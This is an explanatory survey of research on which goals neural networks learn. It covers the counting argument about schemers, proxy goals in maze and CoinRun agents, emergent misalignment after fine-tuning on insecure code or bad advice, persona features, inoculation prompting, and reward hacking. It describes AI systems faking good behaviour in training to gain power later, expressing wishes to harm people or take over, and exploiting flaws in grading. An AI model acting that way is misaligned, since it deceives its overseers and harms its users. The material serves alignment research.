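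Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, measured how much one training stage affects the next. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with on-policy distillation, in which a larger model gives feedback on every word the small one writes, and then tested it on mathematics and science questions. A short period of supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised the small model's best accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%. Reinforcement learning beforehand gave it a much higher starting accuracy of 38.5%, but the same distillation then reduced this to 28.4%. The small model moved closer to the larger one throughout, so distillation was achieving its own objective while the model got worse at the task. Acikgoz and colleagues measured skill and did not test what the models were trying to achieve, but their results show that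 the same training stage can improve or worsen a model depending on what came before it.

### Language models from different seeds

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data with different random seeds. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. A harder test included pairs in which the subject and object change places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On those pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

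*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes copies of a language model that differed only in the random starting point of a small output layer and the random grouping of examples. Some copies had learned to use grammar. Others relied on the two sentences containing the same words, which is a good proxy for the intended task because it works on nearly all the training data. The paper also cites later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups of copies occupied separate regions of parameter space, with worse solutions in between. The seed apparently pushed each copy into one of two distinct solutions, which is one of the patterns that Hebbar and Hubinger suggested looking for.

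Larger models do not always vary less between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase recognition task. The standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger.

More recent results are mixed, and most rest on few runs.

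- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five seeds for each fine-tuning set-up. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but in the most extreme one the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.
- *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found moderate variation in models' cognitive biases across three seeds. Averaging the seeds recovered the pattern of the fully fine-tuned model.
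- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), differences between seeds on a model with 35 billion parameters exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe. The standard deviation was 4.4 percentage points, but with three runs the true figure could lie anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7. The language the model reasoned in and the length of its reasoning hardly varied.

Together these studies suggest that seeds usually change how strongly a trait appears but not its direction. The BERT result is an exception, and it appeared only on a test that separated the intended rule from the proxy. None of the three recent studies tested for a split of that kind, so they don't rule it out in larger models.

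#### Early stages in current models

Evidence on the order of whole training stages is more relevant to goals. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed on subjects such as immigration and abortion during post-training. They asked each model 550 questions and had GPT-4o classify its answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning set these opinions quickly. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on one dataset raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on another dataset barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points.

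The next stage, in which the model learns to prefer some answers to others, usually changed the model's opinions much less, though one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same opinions. When they built a dataset in which the two answers took clearly different positions, this stage could reshape the model's opinions, and the result depended on the method.

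Early opinions survived mostly because later training did not push against them. Under the projection rule, the agent likewise keeps its preference for crosses because training on red rings never involves a cross. So a developer who sees an early goal persist can't conclude that it would resist training aimed at removing it.

Studies of pretraining support this. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that some models often lose what they learned from the first kind of data when the later data contain nothing like it. The experiments mostly avoided this by taking the data for every fourth training step from a different source. Other effects of early training are hard to produce later. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that training on abstract data improved a language model's question answering when it came before ordinary text,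 helped less when it came partway through, and on average had no effect when it came afterwards. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), models that saw the same text in different orders went through the same phases of learning but spent different amounts of time in each.

These pretraining studies measured skills and knowledge. Testing goals directly would require giving the same starting model two kinds of post-training in both orders, repeating each order with several seeds, and comparing the results in situations where the two kinds favour different behaviour.

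## Which of the goals that fit the training data a network learns

For Brown and Young's agents, the order of training mattered much less than which goals the training had covered. But even an agent trained on only one goal can learn any of several goals that fit its data. The formal models treat these goals alike, but to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, we need to know how probable each one is.

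Let $G$ be the set of goals consistent with training, and let $w(g)$ be the weight that the learning method gives to goal $g$ before it sees the data. If training only eliminates the goals that don't fit, the probability of ending up with $g$ is

$$P(g\mid\text{data})=\frac{w(g)}{\sum_{h\in G}w(h)}.$$

The data determine which goals belong to $G$ but not their weights, and different weights on the same set can lead to opposite predictions.

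### Four mice and three observations

A mouse at a junction sees which side the cheese is on (left or right), which side the corner is on, and whether a lamp is lit, which makes eight possible situations. Training covers six and leaves out the two in which the lamp is lit and the cheese and the corner are on opposite sides. The mouse learns to go to the cheese in all six training situations. It could go left or right in each of the other two, so four rules fit the training data perfectly.

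| Rule when the lamp is lit and the sides differ | Share if each rule counts once | Share of the parameter settings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 25% | 66.7% |
| Go to the corner | 25% | 0% |
| Go left | 25% | 16.7% |
| Go right | 25% | 16.7% |

The last column comes from the smallest network that could steer the mouse. It codes left and lit as +1, and right and unlit as −1, and it goes left if

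$$w_1\,\text{cheese}+w_2\,\text{corner}+w_3\,\text{lamp}+b>0.$$

Suppose we draw the four parameters independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and discard every setting that makes a mistake in training. For the network to follow the cheese in all eight situations, $w_1$ must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other three parameters. For a given positive $w_1$, the probability of this is $w_1^3/6$, which averages 1/24 over values of $w_1$ between 0 and 1. Since $w_1$ is positive half the time, the overall probability is 1/48. A similar calculation gives 1/192 each for "go left" and "go right".

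No setting produces the mouse that switches to the corner. With the lamp off, it goes left when the cheese is left and the corner right. With the lamp lit, it goes left when the cheese is right and the corner left. These two situations are opposites in every observation, so their totals add up to $2b$. Since the mouse goes left in both, $b$ must be positive. By the same reasoning, the two situations in which it goes right show that $b$ can't be positive.

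A larger network could compute the switching rule and would have different shares. But the training data are the same in both columns, so the preference for cheese in the last column comes entirely from how this network's parameters relate to its behaviour.

### The counting argument

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines an argument that treats a far larger set of goals much as the 25% column treats the four rules. It concerns *schemers*, models that behave well in training as a way of gaining power to pursue some other goal later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an *episode*, which is one bounded stretch of activity. Several kinds of model would score well:

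- a model that values the coins;
- a model that values something that nearly always accompanies the coins;
- a model that values the reward for the episode;
- a schemer, which might value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time.

A schemer collects the coins because a model that fails in training may be changed before it can act on its real goal. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, provided that behaving well in training actually serves the goal. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to score well. The possible models that score well therefore include more schemers than non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

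Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. It assumes that training is equally likely to select any individual model that scores well, but the kinds of model differ in ways that may affect which kind training selects. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a diner who prefers Mexican food may still choose it.

The argument can also underestimate how strongly training can select among goals. Carlsmith supposes that there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of *gradient descent*, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters, can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio. He understands from an informal conversation that a very large training run may involve more than a million steps.

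This calculation requires a difference between the models that training steps can select on. If a schemer and an honest model score equally well and are equally easy to reach, nothing makes further steps favour the honest one. Carlsmith hopes that scheming is a disadvantage, because a schemer has to use computation to work out when to behave well. Training might then remove the schemer, even if doing so has some drawbacks.

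Carlsmith does accept a "hazy" counting argument, which he calls unprincipled and informal. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid them, he gives the possibility substantial weight.

### An argument that would rule out generalisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises its training examples may do anything on other inputs. There are more memorisers than generalisers, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce a memoriser. But in practice, networks usually learn patterns that hold beyond their training data.

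One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which allows about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ different functions from pairs to sums. Training on 992 problems leaves about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions that get every training problem right. If the network were equally likely to learn any of them, its chance of getting even half of the remaining problems right would be less than one in $10^{184{,}000{,}000}$. The network nevertheless generalised to problems it had not seen.

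One possible explanation is that networks can't represent the useless functions. Belrose and Pope reject this, citing experiments in which Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on data outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalised well. So gradient descent could have reached bad solutions but ordinarily didn't.

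Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour any. The probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For the mouse, the cheese-follower gets a probability of 25% under indifference among the four rules, 50% under indifference between "follows the cheese everywhere" and "doesn't", and 67% under indifference among parameter settings.

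*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, which shows that "random chord" has no definite meaning until we specify how to choose the chord. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the disc.

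### Counting parameter settings or programs

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said that he had been counting the many ways to implement each function, whether as parameter settings or as algorithms.

He illustrated the difference with data points that lie on a straight line. There are many ways to memorise the points, but many programs also draw the line, because one can add useless bits to a program without changing what it does. Suppose all programs are 100 bits long and drawing the line takes 20 bits. The other 80 bits are free, so $2^{80}$ programs draw the line. If storing the points separately takes 50 bits, the remaining 50 can specify what happens elsewhere, which gives $2^{50}$ memorising programs in total. The line-drawing programs outnumber them by $2^{30}$, or about a billion, to one.

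Counting programs in this way therefore favours simple functions and correctly predicts generalisation. It also makes the argument about schemers clearer. Suppose specifying the intended goal takes $h$ bits, and a schemer needs $s$ more bits than an honest model for the reasoning that makes it behave well in training. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, so the $h$ bits that specify it can take almost any value. There are about $2^{h-s}$ schemers for every model with the intended goal. If $h$ is 30 and $s$ is 10, schemers outnumber honest models by about a million to one, and if $s$ is 50 instead, the ratio is reversed.

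Neither number has an agreed value for a neural network. One commenter on the essay argues that $s$ is small for the systems people worry about, since anyone discussing a powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive. The commenter accepts that deception takes more computation, because a deceiver must track both the truth and its false story, so a weighting that penalises long computation would count against schemers. However, the commenter thinks this effect might be tiny. The argument has little relevance to an agent like the one in CoinRun, which is far from able to scheme.

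Belrose and Pope think that what is known about networks counts against scheming. A deep network behaves somewhat like a collection of shallower ones, which would make long chains of conditional reasoning hard to learn. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. These points are suggestive, but Belrose and Pope give them only briefly. A schemer might also need only one abstract feature, such as "this is not a test", and its behaviour could change smoothly with that feature.

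#### Does the notation add anything?

Critics of Hubinger's reply questioned whether an argument about programs applies to neural networks. His formal version used the *universal prior*, which weights every possible program by its length. No computer can calculate this prior, and Belrose saw no reason to expect conclusions based on it to apply to gradient descent. The critics also doubted that Hubinger had always been counting parameter settings, because in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he had described essentially one model of the most obedient kind, although countless parameter settings would produce the same behaviour. He answered that the talk was a high-level explanation.

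One critic went further and said that the symbols merely restated vague intuitions, such as the idea that a network divides neatly into a goal and the machinery that pursues it. The critic added that this made the argument harder to criticise and that, in their experience, formality had tended to give concerns about deception unearned credibility. Hubinger replied that the universal prior was not his reason for expecting deception. He had introduced it to show where he thought the essay's reasoning about counting was mathematically unsound.

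Both have a point. The calculation with the line exposes a mistake in the counting of functions that would be hard to show as clearly without it. But it can't give values for $h$ and $s$, so the expression $2^{h-s}$ may make a reader more confident that schemers are common without providing any evidence that they are. Hubinger acknowledged that it is hard to connect a more realistic prior, derived from the mathematics of wide networks, to a high-level property like deception.

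#### Random parameters and gradient descent

Counting parameter settings predicts what training will produce only if gradient descent tends to find the functions that occupy the most parameter space. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often gradient descent found a given function with an estimate of how often random parameters that fit the same data would compute it. The two correlated closely, which suggested that the network's architecture mostly determines which of the functions that fit the data it learns.

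Later work found a larger role for gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024) compared random and trained networks that fitted very small training sets. Greater depth made both kinds generalise worse, so the architecture caused that effect. Greater width improved generalisation because of gradient descent. A function's share of parameter space is therefore a reasonable first estimate of its weight, at least for small classification tasks. These studies didn't measure the weight of a goal.

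### Whether a network has a goal to count

Belrose and Pope also object that goals are the wrong things to count. The strict argument makes most sense if a network has a "goal slot", so that one could swap in a new goal and the rest of the network would pursue it just as competently. They think training is unlikely to build this, because the rest of the network would have to keep information that is useless for its current task. In their view, a network learns behaviours that suit particular contexts, and a goal is a description that people apply to the result.

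Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit objective may not explain what a system does. For example, a hospital's planning system might ask a language model for several surgical plans and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect stronger search to find plans that merely fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room without operating, rather than cunning ways to pursue the objective, such as blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

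Carlsmith replied that explicitly represented goals explain a lot of human behaviour. For example, people buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will get them there. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a thin sense. But if models reason about their goals as strategic humans do, he thinks the worry about scheming applies. This part of the dispute is about what kind of network training produces, so better counting can't resolve it.

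### How much uncertainty justifies

Belrose and Pope apply their parallel to the hazy argument as well. There seem to be many ways for a network to memorise its training data, so by the same reasoning we should have given substantial weight to the possibility that networks would do so. Networks generally don't, so Belrose and Pope conclude that the hazy argument is no better than the strict one. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

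In his reply, Carlsmith accepted that the hazy argument would have given memorisation substantial weight, but he didn't think this was unreasonable before anyone had the evidence. Suppose a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes might sensibly guess that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. They would learn little about what he eats from finding out that he prefers golf to the cinema, even though the town has more cinemas than golf courses.

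The evidence from generalisation counts against schemers only if it shows that training favours some property they lack. Carlsmith asked what that property is. If it is behaving similarly in training and in new situations, schemers arguably have it, because they pursue the same goal in both. If it is simplicity, the question is again whether schemers are simple. He added that if good evidence shows that training disfavours schemers, the merits of the counting argument matter much less.

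Belrose answered that indifference can be reasonable when our purposes determine which units matter. A detective with a thousand suspects cares about individual people, and so has a reason to start by suspecting each of them equally. We have no similar basis for choosing how to divide up goals.

Some of the disagreement is about which kind of training people have in mind. Turner, who also rejects the counting argument, limited his case to models that learn to predict text and then receive light further training. Carlsmith's estimate was for goal-directed models trained on diverse, long tasks, and Hubinger also considered deception unlikely in purely predictive models. Developers now train agents extensively by rewarding results on tasks, so the evidence that networks generalise well from fixed examples applies less directly to the systems that most worry Carlsmith.

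*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position, that counting should give us some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the space we count resembles the way training works. A commenter objects that intended goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space unless someone built a preference for them into it. The reply is that legs would be just as rare among the possible genomes for creatures at least as intelligent as a mouse, since most of those creatures would be blobs of brain, yet evolution easily produces legs. The commenter still thinks the initial odds matter, but agrees that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change them.

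### Moving the coin

Experiments that vary the training data give more direct evidence about which goals networks learn. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels made agents much less likely to run past it, and the effect grew as they randomized more levels. They recorded separately how often agents died or got stuck, so that these failures wouldn't count as pursuit of the wrong goal.

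Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of a level missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. They may have been slightly attracted to the coin, but Shah and colleagues found almost no such difference when they repeated the experiment.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay uses the 2% result against the strict counting argument. A vast number of strange policies would fit the randomised levels without seeking coins elsewhere, but the network learned something much closer to the intended goal. This is good evidence that training doesn't select uniformly from the policies that fit, but it doesn't show that training prefers intended goals. When the coin was always at the end, "move right" and "get the coin" both fitted perfectly, and the network learned to move right. A preference for whatever is easiest to learn would explain both results.

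Variety in the training data doesn't always help so quickly. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner learned to go there. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The training data already contained evidence against "go to the exact corner", but less evidence against "go towards the top right", which still led the agent close to the cheese.

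### How rare can the evidence be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels much more widely, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They used three games in which a mouse moves around a grid:

- *Cheese in the corner.* The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy is to go there.
- *Cheese on a dish.* The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
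- *Keys and chests.* The mouse collects keys and earns rewards by opening chests with them. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse with the proxy goal wastes time on keys it doesn't need.

They compared standard training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, with two methods that try to minimise worst-case regret. *Prioritized level replay* samples levels from the same distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and trains the agent on those with the highest estimates. *ACCEL* does the same, but also makes small random edits to those levels and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret. They then tested each trained agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

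| Game | Standard training generalised as intended from about | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 10% distinguishing levels | All versions succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | Succeeded at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | 10% | Succeeded at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training |

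When standard training failed, the agents still did well in the ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the levels that distinguished it from the intended one, so they had learned to pursue the wrong goal competently. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game.

The theorem about rare distinguishing levels shows that a proxy can survive when the share of those levels is no more than the training tolerance. It doesn't predict that the corner will survive at the same share where the dish disappears. The two games used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, so the difference suggests that this combination favours some proxies over others. But the games also differ in other ways, including how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy in a distinguishing level, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of those differences from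 inductive bias.

#### Why the guarantee failed in practice

Regret-based training addresses the weighting problem by removing proxies from the set of goals that fit the training data, so that their weights matter less. In theory, minimising worst-case regret guarantees near-optimal behaviour however small the share of levels that distinguish the proxies from the intended goal. In the experiments, most versions failed once that share became small enough, because the adversary could not find those levels.

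Prioritized level replay can repeat a level only after sampling it. When one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, the adversary rarely has one to repeat, and with none in the training distribution it never does. ACCEL could multiply the distinguishing levels it found, but in the main experiments its edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the misgeneralisation even though the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. Designers have to let the adversary vary the feature the proxy depends on, such as the position of the cheese, but they don't need to know the proxy in advance.

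The other difficulty is measuring regret, because it requires knowing the best possible return. In one version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated this exactly with an algorithm that solved each maze. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games at every share above zero that they tested. In the other version, they used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9 but the agent has never earned more than 0.3. Its true regret is 0.6, but the estimate is zero, so the adversary does not favor that level. This happened easily in the game with keys and chests, where an agent was unlikely to do well by chance in levels with few chests. ACCEL's extra freedom to edit levels then led the adversary further toward the wrong levels.

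Some agents learned neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" consistently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training set-up in a single maze, moving the cheese to 122 different positions. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels or a better adversary found the cheese in more of those positions. An agent that finds the cheese in some positions and ignores it in others fits neither goal, so assigning weights to those two goals alone would not have predicted what it learned.

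## How pretraining shapes what later training teaches

The calculation for the four mice used randomly drawn network parameters, but a language model starts post-training with the parameters it learned in pretraining. It already has concepts such as cheese, corners and dishonest programmers, and later training tends to build on them.

A mouse with two adjustable parameters shows how an earlier stage can decide between goals that fit the later stage equally well. Suppose earlier training has given the network an internal signal of strength $A$ for the side the cheese is on, and another of strength $B$ for the side the corner is on. The mouse goes left if

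$$s=uA\,\text{cheese}+vB\,\text{corner}$$

is positive, where cheese and corner are +1 for left and −1 for right. The second stage of training changes only $u$ and $v$, which start at zero, and the cheese is always in the corner. Each update then changes $u$ in proportion to $A$ and $v$ in proportion to $B$, so the cheese's contribution to the score grows as $A^2$ and the corner's as $B^2$. If $A$ is 3 and $B$ is 1, the cheese ends up with nine times as much influence, and the mouse goes to the cheese when the two are on opposite sides. If the strengths are the other way round, it goes to the corner. The mazes and the reward in the second stage are the same in both cases.

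The network comes to rely more on the stronger signal because using it takes a smaller change. To reach a score of 2 with these strengths, training moves $u$ to 0.6 and $v$ to 0.2. Reaching 2 through the corner signal alone would mean moving $v$ to 2, about three times as far. Real training also changes the signals themselves, so these ratios are only a guide.

### Architecture against initial weights

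A learner's inductive bias can come from its *architecture*, the way its parts connect, or from its *initial weights*, the parameter values it starts with. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how far initial weights can override architecture. They used *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many related tasks to find initial weights, and a step size for each weight, that let it learn a new task in a single update. They meta-trained 430 networks of four architectures: plain layered networks, convolutional networks (designed for images), LSTMs (which read a sequence with a running memory) and transformers (the design behind most language models). For comparison, they trained the same architectures from random weights for up to 200 updates.

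| Task | Accuracy from random weights, after 200 updates | Accuracy from meta-learned weights, after one update |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a rule about objects from 5 examples | 63.5% to 73.4% | 82.3% to 85.8% |
| Tell 20 handwritten characters apart from 5 examples of each | 8.3% to 73.6% | 26.0% to 94.9% |

The ranges cover the different architectures and, in the first task, two ways of presenting the objects. Good starting weights nearly eliminated the differences in the first task. In the second, they raised the transformer from 11.9% to 89.6%, above the 73.6% that the convolutional network reached from random weights, but the LSTM still did poorly.

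Architecture mattered more when the new tasks differed from the earlier ones. When meta-training covered only ancient alphabets, the transformer's accuracy fell to 55.4%, while the convolutional network still reached 89.8%.

Starting weights can also make learning worse. In a third task, networks had to infer which modulus had produced a set of numbers (with modulus 7, 9 becomes 2). They were meta-trained on moduli up to 20, then tested on moduli from 21 to 40. Even with 100 examples, every kind of meta-trained network had a larger error than the same architecture after one update from random weights. The worst had a squared error of 113, compared with 38 from random weights. Bencomo and colleagues found that an LSTM fitted curves resembling the moduli it had trained on, although the examples clearly indicated a different one.

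Unlike ordinary pretraining, meta-learning optimises the starting weights for quick learning. These experiments also used small networks on tasks that had right answers and did not involve goals. They show how much starting weights can affect later learning, but not how pretraining on text affects it.

### Text as a prior

The usual way to describe the effect of pretraining is as a *prior* over hypotheses about how the model will behave. If $h$ is one such hypothesis, then

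$$P(h\mid\text{text, new data})\propto P(h\mid\text{text})\times P(\text{new data}\mid h).$$

The first factor replaces the unspecified weight $w(g)$ used earlier for a goal. The second measures how well the hypothesis fits, whereas in the formal models a goal either fits or doesn't.

Suppose a model could behave like any of three characters, and developers fine-tune it on code with security holes that nobody asked for. Each character's starting percentage and its chance of writing such code are invented.

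| Character | Before fine-tuning | Chance of writing such code | After one example | After two | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 98.9% | 1% | 64% | 3% | 0% |
| Careless with code, otherwise decent | 1% | 50% | 32% | 88% | 91% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 3% | 9% | 9% |

The fine-tuning data quickly rule out the helpful character. The careless and malicious characters fit the data equally well, so the careless one stays ten times as probable as the malicious one however many examples follow. That ratio comes entirely from the pretraining text, and whether the fine-tuned model will threaten its users depends on it.

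If the user had instead asked for insecure code to use in a class, all three characters would probably have written it, so the examples would not have shifted the percentages toward any of them.

The analogy with Bayes' rule is loose in several ways. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the order of the evidence, whereas Brown and Young's maze agents kept traces of their early goals. It also doesn't account for the size of each training update or which parameters developers allow to change. Finally, a 9% probability that the model is malicious is different from a model that gives malicious answers 9% of the time, since the latter could be a single character that occasionally gives such answers.

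### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of such an effect is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Although the data had nothing to do with politics, crime or the future of humanity, the model expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. In the control experiment, users in the training prompts asked for the same kind of code for an educational purpose, and the broad misalignment did not appear in the usual test.

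Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in every field produced broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. Subtly incorrect advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously incorrect advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training behaved much the same way, so the effect does not depend on undoing that training.

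Wang and colleagues also found the effect in reinforcement learning. When a grader rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, the model became broadly misaligned in many of the fields tested. A reward is a single number, whereas supervised examples contain a lot of information about the character who wrote them. Wang and colleagues therefore infer that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

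To look for that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features, on GPT-4o's activity as it read pretraining text. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested which ones controlled the misbehaviour. Amplifying one of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that this feature is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

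This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened something pretraining had built, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning built nothing new, because a tool fitted to pretraining text is best at finding features that matter in that text.

The effect is also easy to weaken. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples after the insecure code. The table of characters suggests why so few could be enough. Suppose the malicious character answers harmlessly 90% of the time and the careless one always does. After 200 harmless answers, the odds of the malicious character relative to the careless one have fallen by a factor of more than a billion. Mixing in ordinary data from the start can also weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models fine-tuned on equal parts harmful advice and ordinary chat showed significant emergent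 misalignment, at 18%, give or take 8 points.

#### How far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, using many training settings. They compared how often the models gave unsafe advice on the training subject with how often they did so on other subjects. They also ran the experiment with flattery. When they converted the rates to a scale based on the normal distribution, which spreads out rates near 0% and 100%, the results for all five models lay close to one straight line for each pair of subjects.

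The line from medicine to home repairs accounted for 97% of the variation. The lines were less accurate for a model left out of the fit, where they accounted for a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in flattery. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved models along the line, so gentler training reduced the spread mainly by teaching less of the narrow behaviour.

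The slope of the line depended on which layers of the network could learn. It was 0.63 when only the first three layers changed and 0.37 when only the last three did. Suppose unsafe medical advice rises from 50% to 84%, one unit on the transformed scale, and unsafe advice about home repairs starts at 16%. The home-repair rate would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. A prior multiplied by fit can't explain the difference, since the pretraining text and the new data were the same in both cases.

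#### Old birds

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025) describes models that generalise from narrow training data in ways that seem unrelated to the lesson, and misalignment is only one of these. In one case that Marks and colleagues describe, a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true between 1876 and 1889. Few reward functions for naming birds would involve the number of states. But text that uses those names tends to come from the nineteenth century, so a model that has learned to predict text could easily connect the two.

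### The same answers under a different prompt

If fine-tuning works partly by changing what the model infers about a speaker, developers should be able to change the result without changing the answers it trains on. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting* by including a request for the unwanted trait in the prompt only during training. Dubiński and colleagues later tested this remedy.

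Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model usually answered in English at test time but still often used capitals. When they added a prompt about capitals instead, it usually dropped the capitals but still often answered in Spanish. The training answers were identical in all these runs.

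Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three set-ups. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and displayed it without the prompt. The effect depended on the prompt's meaning. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced misalignment, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

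Tan and colleagues suggest that such a prompt makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves the model less to learn. In the policy-gradient calculation for the mouse at a junction, the gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the move. By this calculation, if a prompt raises the probability of a behaviour from 5% to 95% before training, the first update is 19 times smaller.

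Two results fit this explanation. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that they could predict the effect of training with a prompt from how strongly the prompt brought out the trait beforehand. When it brought out too much of the trait, training reduced the trait. Tan and colleagues also tested whether the model has to know what a prompt implies. They first taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training, so the prior mattered here too, although the experimenters had supplied it.

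MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that framing also matters in reinforcement learning. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. Their experiments used the coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its products. Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise the main result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*: models that learned to hack the reward also became misaligned on unrelated tasks. When MacDiarmid and colleagues changed how the training prompt presented the hacking, the way the hacking generalised also changed.

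### What a reward function leaves out

If the state includes the user's message, the formal models can distinguish requested from unrequested insecure code. But neither set of training examples includes questions about what the network would do as ruler of the world, so both leave its goals equally undetermined on this point. The trained networks nevertheless answer such questions differently.

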